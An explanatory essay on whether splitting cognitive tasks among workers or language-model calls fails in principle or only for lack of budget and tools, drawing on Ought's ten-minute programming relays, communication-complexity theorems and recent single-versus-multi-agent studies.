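# How to tell whether task decomposition fails in principle or for lack of money and tools

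## Decomposition and the relay experiment that left the question open

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, having people or machines do them separately, and then combining the results. Modern economies depend on it. A company making an electric car gives the motor to one team, the battery to another and the safety tests to a third, and each team splits its share again. Since about 2018, a small group of AI researchers has asked whether thinking can be split up in the same way, so that many workers who each see only a fragment of a problem can together solve what one person solves by keeping the whole problem in view.

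*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. The choice is divided into smaller questions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with either. The question about cost is divided into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and the estimate for construction starts with a search for comparable projects. Whoever does that search doesn't need to know about the choice between designs.

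Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. To multiply 47 by 36, one person can split the problem into 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 and give each part to a different helper. Without learning the original problem, one helper returns 1,410 and the other returns 282. A fourth person adds these to get 1,692.

The multiplication example illustrates most of the terms used here. A worker is a person, or a single call to a language model, that does one subtask and sees only what it receives. The decomposer decides how to split the task, and may be a person, a model or a fixed rule such as "separate the tens from the units". The aggregator combines the workers' results into one answer, here by adding. The protocol is the full set of rules for splitting the task, what each worker sees, what passes between workers and how the results are combined. The context limit is the most that a single worker may read and hold,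 and experimenters set it in minutes, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models read). A handoff is the passing of work from one worker to the next through a message of limited length. Nothing is lost when the helpers in the multiplication hand over a finished number, but a worker who has to stop halfway through a hard problem hands over notes, which leave out anything the worker understood but did not write down.

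### Why alignment researchers cared

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the training for this relies on a person to demonstrate the task or say which of the system's answers are good. This works only if the person can do the task or judge the answers. Christiano and colleagues give examples of tasks that no single human can perform or understand well enough to judge, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. If any thinking task can be split into short, self-contained pieces, people can check the pieces even where they cannot check the whole, and a very capable system can be built from steps that people have checked.

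Their method, Iterated Amplification, turns this idea into a training procedure. A human expert breaks a question into useful subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and uses the copies' answers to answer the original question. The model then trains on the answers this team produces. In the next round the expert has slightly better assistants, so the team's answers improve, and the model trains on those. After many rounds, if all goes well, a single model approximates the output of an exponentially large team of copies of the human, without anyone having to assemble that team.

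The procedure works only if a human with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues don't require the teamwork to be efficient. Even a 10% improvement from ten copies gives the model something to learn from, and the copies can work one after another when a task doesn't allow them to work side by side. But their own experiments could not show that people can meet this requirement, because a hand-written program did the splitting in all five of the algorithmic puzzles they trained models on. In one puzzle, the model must find where an element ends up after a fixed shuffle, σ, has been repeated many times. For an even number of repetitions, the program uses the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) to split the problem into finding where the element lands after half the shuffles, then starting from there and doing the other half. Few real questions come with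 an identity like that, and the researchers say their results shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco with Christiano on its board, set out to test this with people. *Factored Cognition*, the project's web page, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time. If each copy has 100 assistants too, there are 10,000 at the lowest level, and more levels can be added in the same way. The problem is to work out which questions the person could then answer, and whether any would stay out of reach however many levels were added.

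The optimistic answer is the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, which, in the loose form Ought used, holds that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that are self-contained and easier than the original. A cognitive task is one whose goal is to provide information or answer a question. A subtask is self-contained if a worker can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. Someone working on part of a hard physics problem, for example, need not even know that it involves physics. Ordinary teamwork falls well short of this condition, since everybody at a car company knows that they are making cars.

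Ought gave each worker ten minutes in its first large test. The limit was short because the plan was to train a model to imitate the workers. Researchers can record thousands of examples of people working for ten minutes, but hardly anyone could collect records of people thinking for ten years. However, the loose form of the hypothesis doesn't limit the number of workers, which affects how to interpret a failure.

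Ought tried two kinds of protocol. In a tree, the decomposer splits a question into subquestions, which different workers answer independently. Each worker sees only their own node of the tree and may split their subquestion further. In a relay, workers take turns on the same piece of work, each continuing from where the last one stopped, and they don't have to phrase the work as questions and answers. Ought built a web application for each protocol, Mosaic and Relay, and described Relay as a way to find out which strategies people invent when the software doesn't require a tree.

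Relays have since become a common way to run language models on long jobs. For instance, the system in *OneDayAgent* (2026) splits a long everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks. The model working on a later subtask receives the accumulated state of the task but not the full record of the earlier steps, which makes this a handoff in the sense above, with a model on both sides.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

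Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's two co-authors, had the idea for the experiment. He wanted to know how much slower it is to solve a problem when fresh people work on it in ten-minute chunks, and how that slowdown changes with the length of the chunk. Ten-second chunks seemed impossible to him, and two-week chunks much easier. The slowdown factor measures this as the total work a decomposed team needs divided by the work one person needs alone.

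Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the experiment for Ought between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematical insight and then a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Project Euler suits this kind of experiment because the site checks answers automatically. Goldhaber and his colleague Owain Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower.

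The first player received only the text of the problem, a shared Google document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the document and the code. This continued until someone computed the right answer or no more players came. There were few rules besides the time limit. Nobody told the players how to split the problem, so each player both decomposed it and worked on it, and the notes could be any length.

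The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Most volunteers worked on a few problems and a smaller group did much of the work, which left the work spread thinly across the problems.

Spread evenly, 48 hours over 40 problems comes to 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. That is within the 20 to 90 minutes estimated for one person working alone, and the relay players had to spend part of every turn reading. The time was actually spread very unevenly, as four of the problems show. The times below assume ten minutes for each link in the chain.

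| Problem | Links in the chain | Relay time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | about 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | about 70 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | about 2 hours 10 minutes | Unsolved; the answer was off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | about 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved; a one-line bug remained in the code |

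These times are not enough to calculate how much slower the relay was than one person working alone. Three of the four problems were still unsolved when the players stopped, so we don't know how much longer the relay would have needed. Ought also did not time people who solved the same problems alone. Goldhaber and Evans therefore concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at problems of this type.

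Pandigital Step Numbers had the longest chain of players. The task is to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. A program can use a yes-or-no flag for each digit to record which ones have appeared so far. One line of the players' code set the flag for a number's first digit to "no" when it should have been "yes". The players made substantial progress on everything around that line, but the error was still there when the 41st player finished. The code had become so large, and the problem was so complex, that a new player had trouble finding the error in ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans thought the bug probably contributed to the failure.

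Other chains had trouble with their notes. One player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player spent the whole ten minutes reading. Work went much better when an earlier player had left a well-defined job. On one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had written that the program needed a fast test for primes, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to improve the notes unprompted. They labelled entries with square brackets and struck out dead ends so the next person would know what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, they spent several turns tidying the document and writing down next steps.

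### Four candidate causes

When a reader asked Goldhaber what this had taught him about factored cognition in general, he said it had not been particularly informative. The groups had found the problems hard, but he could not tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

The failure may have been a cost limit, meaning one that would disappear with a larger budget and the same protocol. The budget is everything spent on one task, including person-hours, model calls, tokens and money. An average of seven turns per problem is a small budget for a method that everyone expected to be slow. Ought's tree experiments from the same months suggest how slow it can be. Groups of seven to ten people used Mosaic to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance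 test. Ought found that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, and judged that with more time the groups could have solved many or all of those they left unfinished.

The trouble may instead have been the tools, in which case better interfaces, instructions, formats or practice would remove it. The ten-page documents suggest this, and Goldhaber wished for software that let each player show the next one only what mattered. Practice matters because a relay player has to focus on leaving the problem in better shape for a stranger, not on getting as far as possible, and according to Ought people usually needed several turns to get a feel for this. A reader later proposed that every few turns one player should only organise the notes. The players of at least one chain had already come up with the same plan, but no rule required it.

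The third possible cause of failure is a lack of skill, which a more able worker, decomposer or aggregator would overcome under the same context limit. The volunteers varied widely in their ability at Project Euler problems, and some could not have solved them even working alone with unlimited time. Ought acknowledged during the experiment that this made it hard to attribute failures to decomposition, and it had begun running the relay with small fixed teams for that reason.

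The last possibility is that the task cannot be split even in principle, meaning that decomposition would fail at any budget and under every protocol that respects a stated context limit and message length. The chain of 41 is the most suggestive evidence for such a limit, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and perhaps nobody can do that in ten minutes. But a lack of tools explains the chain about as well. Ought found it helpful to write tests for each part of the code, and a test on small numbers might have exposed the faulty line to a player who understood very little else. The result of four solved problems out of 40 is compatible with any of the four causes or a mix of them.

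Ought did not continue the relay. From March 2019 it had people break down the task of checking answers instead of producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that this was partly because interesting tasks had required extremely large trees and checking is often easier than doing. Ought (2020) then reported a study in which people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. Language models later replaced the human workers. Ought (2022) released a programming library for building systems out of many small model calls, and Ought (2023) announced that most of its staff had moved to Elicit, a company it had spun off.

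## What would make a limit principled

Someone who blames Ought's failed relay on too few turns, poor software or weak programmers can test that explanation by supplying what was missing. Blaming the task itself is a much stronger claim, because it implies that no team could succeed. Stating it exactly requires a family of tasks, a context limit for each worker, a maximum length for messages between workers, and a target such as 90% correct answers. The limit is principled if no protocol that respects the context limit and message length can reach the target on that family, whatever the budget.

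A claim that decomposition fails in principle has to be about a family of problems, because any single problem has a trivial protocol. For example, Pandigital Step Numbers has one correct answer, so a relay can solve it in one turn if its rules include that number and its only worker writes it down. The claim also has to hold for every possible worker, including one of unlimited intelligence who sees only the information the protocol provides. Otherwise, the failure may only be due to the workers' limited skill.

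A single protocol that reaches the target at some budget refutes a claim of this form, even if it is wasteful and many other protocols failed before it. The protocol must work across the whole family of tasks and stay within the limits. Ought's relays solved four of 40 Project Euler problems, which doesn't show that relays can solve such problems in general. Similarly, if a team succeeds by secretly passing long messages, that doesn't show that a team limited to short ones could succeed.

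Failed experiments can't establish a limit in principle, though many of them might make one more believable. Each experiment tests one protocol, or a handful, at a budget somebody could afford. An unlimited number of other protocols, and every larger budget, remain untested.

A mathematical proof can show that task decomposition fails in principle, because it covers all protocols. Without a proof, the best substitute is a measured trend, such as accuracy that levels off below the target as the budget grows, together with a mechanism that explains it. The mechanism matters because a plateau alone may be a quirk of the one protocol the experimenters chose.

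### What two workers have to tell each other

Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that began in 1979, supplies proofs of this kind. In its standard setting, two parties each hold part of the data, and researchers study how many bits they must exchange to compute something that depends on both parts. The theory doesn't limit how clever the parties are or how long they think, so its lower bounds apply to programmers, language models and anything else that might do the work.

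Suppose two workers each hold half of a long string of zeros and ones and want to know whether the total number of ones is odd. This is the parity problem, and the workers can solve it by communicating one bit, however long the string is. One worker tells the other whether their half contains an odd number of ones, and the other combines this with their own count.

Now suppose that each worker holds a list of the hours when one person is free, out of n possible hours, and they want to know whether the two lists overlap. No short summary of a list is enough. Consider the cases in which the second person is free at exactly the hours when the first is busy. There are 2ⁿ such cases, one for every possible first list, and the right answer is always "no overlap". Suppose the workers exchange the same messages in two of these cases, where the first worker's list is S in one and T in the other. If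 the first worker gets S and the second gets the list that belonged with T, each sees a list and messages that fit one of the original cases, so they exchange the same messages again and answer "no overlap". The same happens if the first worker gets T and the second gets the list that belonged with S. But because S and T differ, at least one of these new pairs does overlap, and there the answer is wrong. Each of the 2ⁿ cases therefore needs a different conversation, which takes at least n bits.

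Allowing a few mistakes doesn't reduce the number of bits much. For two lists of k items each, it is still proportional to k, a lower bound that *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012) credits to Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger. The same paper proves that if only one of the workers may send messages, the number of bits rises to about k log k, as long as the lists are short compared with the range of possible items.

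For other tasks, allowing occasional mistakes greatly reduces how much workers need to communicate. Two workers need to exchange as many bits as a file contains to be certain whether their two long files are identical. If they share a list of random numbers and accept one error in a million comparisons, about 20 bits are enough, because each bit is the result of a random check that two different files pass only half the time. A claim about a principled limit therefore has to state how accurate the result must be.

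These theorems establish a principled limit only when the rules cap the total communication between the workers. If there are a million possible hours and the rules allow one message of 1,000 bits, no pair of workers can always decide correctly whether the lists overlap. If the rules allow any number of such messages, the same theorem shows only that the workers need at least 1,000 of them to always decide correctly. A bound of this kind can never exceed the size of the data, because a worker can always send everything they have.

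#### When the reader cannot ask

A relay is closer to a problem called INDEX, in which one party holds a table of n yes-or-no entries and the other wants to know a single entry. If the table holder must send one message without knowing which entry the other needs, the message's length must be proportional to n, even when some error is acceptable. If the other party can ask first, it can send the entry's number in only about log₂ n bits, as the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain. For a table of a million entries, that is 20 bits for the question and one for the reply.

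Like the table holder, a player who leaves a relay after ten minutes doesn't know what the next player will need and can't be asked later. This would explain the ten-page documents in Ought's experiment, but it doesn't establish a principled limit there. Every player could read the original problem and all the code, so a later player could in principle work out again whatever an earlier one hadn't written down.

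Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested language models on INDEX. One agent held a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions, and another knew which error code to look up. Messages had to fit in 64 tokens. When the agent with the code asked first, two versions of the model Qwen3.5 answered all 100 cases correctly. When a fixed rule instead sent as many rows of the manual as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. The theorem doesn't explain the 26 failures, because 64 yes-or-no entries are only 64 bits, which fit in 16 hexadecimal characters. With the table compressed that way, the larger model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without needing a question first. The failures came from a wordy format and were avoidable within 64 tokens, which makes them a tooling limit.

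With 1,024 entries, the compressed table fitted within 256 tokens, but the model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model already had the information but needed more reasoning tokens to use it.

Another of their tasks has a limit that a larger budget can't remove. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one the company delivered. Suppose the agents may only report how probable they think a match is. If both connectors are equally likely, each agent will honestly report 50% whatever it has seen, so the reports contain no information about the answer. Collecting more reports or combining them better wouldn't help, but if one agent could name its connector in a one-bit message, the other could tell whether the two match.

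#### Chasing pointers

Some tasks need many exchanges because each question depends on the previous answer. In the pointer-chasing problem, each of two workers has a book with n entries, and every entry in one book names an entry in the other. They must start at a given entry and follow the chain for a fixed number of steps. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious method, in which the workers take turns announcing the next entry.

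For books of a million entries, each announcement takes 20 bits, so a chain of eleven entries takes ten messages and 200 bits. The worker who receives the last message then looks up the final entry. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, proved that if the worker without the first entry must speak first and there are still only ten messages, a method that never errs must use at least n/8 bits, where n is the number of entries in each book. Here that is 125,000 bits. Allowing only nine messages has practically the same effect, because adding an empty message at the start makes a ten-message conversation that the wrong worker begins.

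The effect of losing one message depends on the length of the chain. For chains much shorter than the square root of n, it greatly increases the communication needed, even for workers who may sometimes err. For longer chains it hardly matters, since Fischer and colleagues show that following the chain step by step uses nearly the least communication possible with any number of messages, and a known method with one message fewer uses about the same amount.

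In a tree of workers, adding levels has the same effect as adding messages, because a worker who has looked up one entry can pass the rest of the chain to a worker below. A tree with enough levels can therefore follow the whole chain, but one with a fixed maximum depth and short messages will fail on long enough chains. A decomposer who must write every subquestion before seeing any answers is the most limited.

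### Five possible messages

The overlap and pointer problems are hard because neither worker may look at the other's data. If workers can reread the original data as often as they like, they need to pass far less to each other. David Barrington proved a case of this in 1989.

In one kind of relay, each worker reads one bit of the input and passes on a number from 1 to 5. The protocol tracks whose turn it is and specifies which bit each worker reads and how to change the number. Such a relay seems able to do very little. For example, deciding whether most of 1,000 bits are ones appears to need a running count, which a number from 1 to 5 can't hold. Computer scientists had conjectured that such relays could not take a majority vote without becoming impractically long.

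Barrington showed that these workers can evaluate any logical formula. His method depends on a way to test whether two bits, x and y, are both one. It uses two rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 5. Rearrangement A sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1. Rearrangement B sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 back to 1. Four workers apply A, B, the reverse of A and the reverse of B, in that order. Each worker acts only if the bit they read is one, and otherwise passes the number on unchanged. Starting from 1, the relay goes as follows.

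| Bits | After A (reads x) | After B (reads y) | After reverse of A (reads x) | After reverse of B (reads y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0, y = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either bit is zero, the remaining moves cancel and the number returns to its starting value. If both are one, the order of the moves matters and the number ends up at 3.

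Two workers passing a single bit could do this more simply. The advantage of the longer method is that the four workers together behave like one worker on a larger scale: when both bits are one, they rearrange all five numbers in a single cycle, and otherwise they change nothing. A team of four can therefore take the place of a single worker in a bigger relay, without any need for a larger message. Each further layer of the formula multiplies the number of workers by four, so a formula of depth d takes about 4ᵈ steps. (Turning a "yes" into a "no" costs nothing extra, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not".)

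At depth 10 this comes to 1,048,576 steps. A formula of that depth has at most 1,024 places where an input bit enters. A person working alone would read each of them once and keep about ten intermediate results in mind, so the relay is roughly a thousand times slower. Because its messages are so small, it has to read the same data repeatedly.

Every yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits has some formula, even if it is only a list of all the inputs for which the answer is "yes". The theorem therefore implies that messages with five possible values are enough, given a large enough budget, whenever workers can reread the input and somebody can write down a formula. In those cases, the limited capacity of a message is not an obstacle in principle. A claim that decomposition must fail needs another basis, such as material that workers can see only once or a cap on the number of handoffs.

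But the protocol has to contain the formula, so whoever designs Barrington's relay must already know how to compute the answer. Ought's players had to work out what program to write. Working that out may be the hardest part of a problem to split, and the theorem doesn't address that part.

### A need for memory that went away

A 2025 proof overturned another apparent limit. Computer scientists had long assumed that a computation lasting t steps could need nearly t units of memory. The best general method, from 1975, needed about t/log t, and researchers had based other results on the assumption that nobody could do much better. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about √(t log t) is enough. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory for a trillion-step computation from about 25 billion units to about six million. The theorem applies to multitape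 Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer, and Williams does not know how to extend it to all computers that can jump to any place in memory.

His proof decomposes the long computation into blocks of time and treats each block as a node in a tree. Each node's value depends on the results of a few earlier blocks. Finding the value at the top is a problem called Tree Evaluation, which has the same structure as one of Ought's trees, except that a fixed rule replaces the person at each node. The obvious method finishes one branch at a time and stores a full intermediate result for every level. For Williams's trees, this would use about t units of memory, which saves nothing.

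The researchers who defined Tree Evaluation conjectured that no method could solve it with extremely little memory. They hoped to use it to prove that some problems that computers can solve quickly need more than a tiny amount of memory. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found that each additional level of the tree needs only a few bits. Their method reuses memory that is already full by adding new values to the old ones and subtracting them later. Williams applied the method to his tree and chose the block length to balance the memory for one block against the memory for all the levels.

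The running time of Cook and Mertz's method still grew faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, have since reduced it to a polynomial by using slightly more memory. Within a few years, researchers found a slow way to do a task that had looked impossible in so little memory, and then a much faster one, so it would have been a mistake to infer a principled limit from the earlier failures.

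The same history suggests that proofs of principled limits will be rare for realistic tasks, because it is very hard to prove that a task needs a certain amount of time or memory. Before Williams's paper, researchers had proved only that, in general models of computation, some problems solvable in memory proportional to the input length n need at least about n log n steps, barely more than it takes to read the input.

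### Possible at exponential cost

Under the definition above, even a task that takes an astronomical number of workers has only a cost limit. For example, a corollary of Williams's theorem turns a circuit of s logic gates into a branching program, a flowchart that reads one input bit at each step. Barrington's relay is a branching program with only five possible states at each step. Williams's programs can have size 2ᵏ, where k is √s times some logarithmic factors. Even without those factors, a circuit of 10,000 gates gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, which is more workers than any organisation will ever hire.

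The word "exponential" can also make the number of steps sound worse than it is. Barrington's 4ᵈ is exponential in the depth d of the formula, but a full formula of that depth has 2ᵈ inputs, so the number of steps is only the square of the number of inputs. The number of steps becomes impractically large when the formula is deep relative to the number of inputs. For an arbitrary function of 100 bits, listing all the "yes" cases can give a formula of depth 107, and the relay would then need more than 10⁶⁴ workers.

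Another difficulty with unlimited budgets is that they allow brute force. If a team can check a proposed answer in small pieces, it can also find the answer by checking every possible text of a given length. Whether people can split the work of solving a problem then depends only on whether they can split the work of checking a solution, which isn't what people usually mean when they ask whether thinking can be decomposed.

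A claim about decomposition is therefore much more useful if it includes a rate of growth. "This protocol needs ten times the work of one person at every size" and "the slowdown factor doubles with each additional step" both describe cost limits, but only the first leaves much hope of solving large problems. How much growth is tolerable depends on the purpose. Somebody paying for model calls can't afford exponential growth for long. Iterated Amplification may still work with an exponential tree because it never has to assemble the whole team, provided that each round of training preserves the quality of the answers.

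### The case for the undivided agent

Two papers from March and April 2026 seem at first to offer something stronger, a general proof that splitting work among language models cannot help. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory by which a summary cannot hold more about the answer than its source does. Their argument has four premises:

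1. The workers produce their messages M from the full context C, which the single agent also has, and nothing else about the correct answer Y enters along the way.
2. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). Here I(Y;C) is the mutual information between the answer and the context, meaning how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.
3. Anyone who has C can write the messages themselves and then do whatever the reader of the messages would have done. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate with M.
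4. The single agent makes perfect use of C, so it actually achieves that lowest error rate.

So the single agent does at least as well as the team. The inequality and the step about copying the team are sound. The premise that no new information enters depends on the system's design, and it fails when a worker runs a program, searches a database or reads a document that the single agent never sees. The argument also assumes that language models use their context perfectly, which is doubtful because they often overlook relevant material in a long text.

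The argument also assumes an ideal reader who never has to work anything out. The text of Pandigital Step Numbers completely determines its answer, so in information-theoretic terms, anyone who has read the problem already has all the information about the answer. The hard part is the computation, which mutual information doesn't measure. Tran and Kiela present their argument as one about equal thinking budgets, but the budget doesn't appear in the derivation.

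In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a version for decisions in general. They model a team as a network of agents that pass messages forward until the last one acts. If no new information enters the network, a central decision maker with access to all the same information does at least as well, whatever the measure of loss. When the team has to state probabilities and receives a logarithmic score, the loss from communication is exactly I(Y;H|M), the information about the answer Y that the original material H provides beyond the message M. In a chain of agents, the losses at each handoff add up. They assume that the central decision maker has no context limit and always draws the best possible conclusion, which is again the assumption of perfect use.

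Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require linking several facts, drawn from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the parallel team, workers solve separate subtasks at the same time. In a debate, two agents answer the whole question and criticise each other. The averages below cover both datasets and four models.

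| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because the models barely reason with so few. Above that, the single agent outperforms both teams that split the question, and it keeps most of its lead over the sequential team when the budget grows tenfold. The debate nearly catches up, but its agents all see the entire question, so its success doesn't show that decomposition works.

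These results fit the theory but don't confirm the assumption behind it. In a further experiment, Tran and Kiela made that assumption fail by replacing some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent still did better than the sequential team when 30% of tokens were replaced, but the team did clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences did not.

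Real contexts usually become difficult because they grow long. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) replace the assumption that an agent uses its context perfectly with an error rate that rises as material accumulates. Splitting a task then helps once a fresh context avoids more errors than the handoffs add. If the error rate doesn't rise with length, the single agent always wins, which agrees with both earlier papers. For a task of reconciling a ledger of transactions, Anchan and Sen predicted from separate measurements that splitting would start to win at a depth of ten steps. They then ran one model at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the divided system won each time. They tested no depth near the predicted crossover.

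Even if a model used its whole context perfectly, neither theorem would establish a principled limit. Both compare a team with a single agent, and a team that does worse than the single agent can still reach the target. The team can also do equally well, because the inequality in Tran and Kiela's argument becomes an equality whenever the messages keep all the information relevant to the answer, as the partial products 1,410 and 282 do in the multiplication of 47 by 36. And factored cognition is meant for problems too large for any one worker's context, so there is no single agent to compare the team with.

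The work of Ao and colleagues would yield a principled limit only if someone showed that even the best message of the permitted length leaves too much loss to reach the target. They reduce the design of a team with shared information to finding the best compression of the material into a final message of limited size. But in their theorem, the agent who writes that message sees all of the material. On a multiple-choice question with four options, this agent can send the letter of its answer, which takes two bits and loses nothing that the last agent needs. Accuracy in their own relays fell from 90.7% for one agent to 22.5% for a chain of five, but the theorem doesn't imply that this drop was unavoidable.

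## Raising the number of workers and the budget

An experiment that fails at one budget doesn't show whether a larger budget would help. To find out, experimenters can repeat it at larger and larger budgets, keeping the family of tasks, the context limit, the message length and the protocol the same, and plot the share of tasks the team gets wrong. If this error rate keeps falling towards zero, the original failure was due to too small a budget. If it levels off above the target rate, no amount of the same kind of spending will be enough.

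The budget has to grow in multiplied steps, for example by a factor of four each time, because extra resources usually bring diminishing returns. After a hundred votes on a question, one more changes very little. A simple formula for curves of this kind is:

error(B) = E + A × B^(−a)

Here B is the budget as a multiple of the starting one, and E is the floor, the error that remains however large the budget grows. A is the part of the starting error that spending can remove, and a sets how quickly that part shrinks as the budget grows. If a is 0.5, every quadrupling of the budget halves the removable part.

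### Telling a floor from a slope

Suppose one protocol has an error of 0.20 + 0.40 × B^(−0.5) and another has an error of 0.60 × B^(−0.25). As B grows, the first protocol's error never falls below 20%, while the second's falls towards zero.

| Budget | Error with a floor | Error without a floor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 40.0% | 42.4% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
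| 64 | 25.0% | 21.2% | 3.8 |
| 256 | 22.5% | 15.0% | 7.5 |

An experiment that stops at 16 times the starting budget would probably miss the difference. Over that range, both protocols go from 60% to 30%, and the one with the floor looks slightly better in between.

Telling the two curves apart takes roughly 7.85 × p(1 − p)/d² tasks, where p is the error that the first curve predicts and d is the difference between the two predictions. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 3,200 tasks at B = 4 and about 240 at B = 256. At B = 16 the curves cross, so no number of tasks would tell them apart.

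The wider experiment uses more budget, about 61,000 units for its 240 tasks against 12,800 for the 3,200 small ones. But good tasks with checkable answers are often scarcer than model calls, and the figure of 3,200 assumes that experimenters know both curves exactly and only have to choose between them. In practice they have to estimate the floor from the data. Suppose the measured error is 60% at B = 1 and 30% at B = 16. If the error at B = 4 is 40%, the formula gives a floor of 20%. If it is 41%, the floor is 15%, and if it is 42%, the floor is 6%. With 200 tasks, the standard error of that middle measurement is about 3.5 points, so the estimated floor could fall anywhere in this range or well outside it.

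An error clearly below 20% at a large budget, such as B = 256, rules out a floor of 20%, whatever formula the curve follows. But an error that seems stuck at 22% doesn't prove there is a floor, because it may still be falling too slowly to notice.

In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the sequential team's error fell by only 2.3 points as the cap on thinking tokens rose from 100 to 10,000. A curve of the form above that passes through the team's three results has a floor of about 60%. The changes are so small that a little noise would move this floor a long way, and the models may have stopped thinking well before they reached the cap. The single agent's error at the highest cap was only about four points lower than the team's, so most of the apparent floor is probably not caused by splitting the task. Such a comparison is fair only when both use equal resources, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi,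 2026) recommends recording six of them separately: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools.

### Votes, turns and depth

A larger budget can pay for more votes on each step, more turns in a sequence or more levels in a tree. These remove different kinds of error, so increasing one can stop reducing errors while increasing another would still help.

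In voting, several workers do the same subtask and the protocol keeps the most common answer. Adding votes removes random slips, but it doesn't help if the subtask is too hard for the workers or if they aren't shown a fact they need.

More turns let the team finish tasks that need more steps than the old limit allowed. A relay that needs 30 turns will fail every time if the rules stop it after 10, even if a hundred workers vote on every turn. Ought's unfinished relays may have needed more turns than they were given. Every new turn also adds a handoff, where information can get lost.

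A deeper tree splits the pieces further, which makes the questions at the bottom easier, but the cost rises quickly. If every question has two subquestions, the bottom of the tree needs 1,024 workers after ten levels and more than a million after twenty. Each new level also adds aggregators who can make mistakes, so the error may fall at first and then rise unless the team also votes more.

If experimenters increase all three at once, they can't tell which one helped. In one test in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had the small model GPT-4.1 mini multiply large numbers, and they raised only the number of votes. A model proposes several ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers, and further calls vote on the proposals. The system repeats this on each part for a fixed five levels, and it also votes on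 the answers at the bottom and on each combined answer. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The errors with fewer votes were therefore mostly due to a limited budget, and the system did not need more levels.

### When the voters share a mistake

Copies of one language model share the same training, so they often get the same questions wrong. Anchan and Sen work out how this affects a majority vote in a simple case. With probability r, a single random draw makes all the copies right or all of them wrong. Otherwise, each copy errs independently. Each copy's error rate is e in both cases, and r is also the correlation between any two copies' errors. Adding voters removes the independent errors but not the shared ones, so the vote's error rate levels off at r × e.

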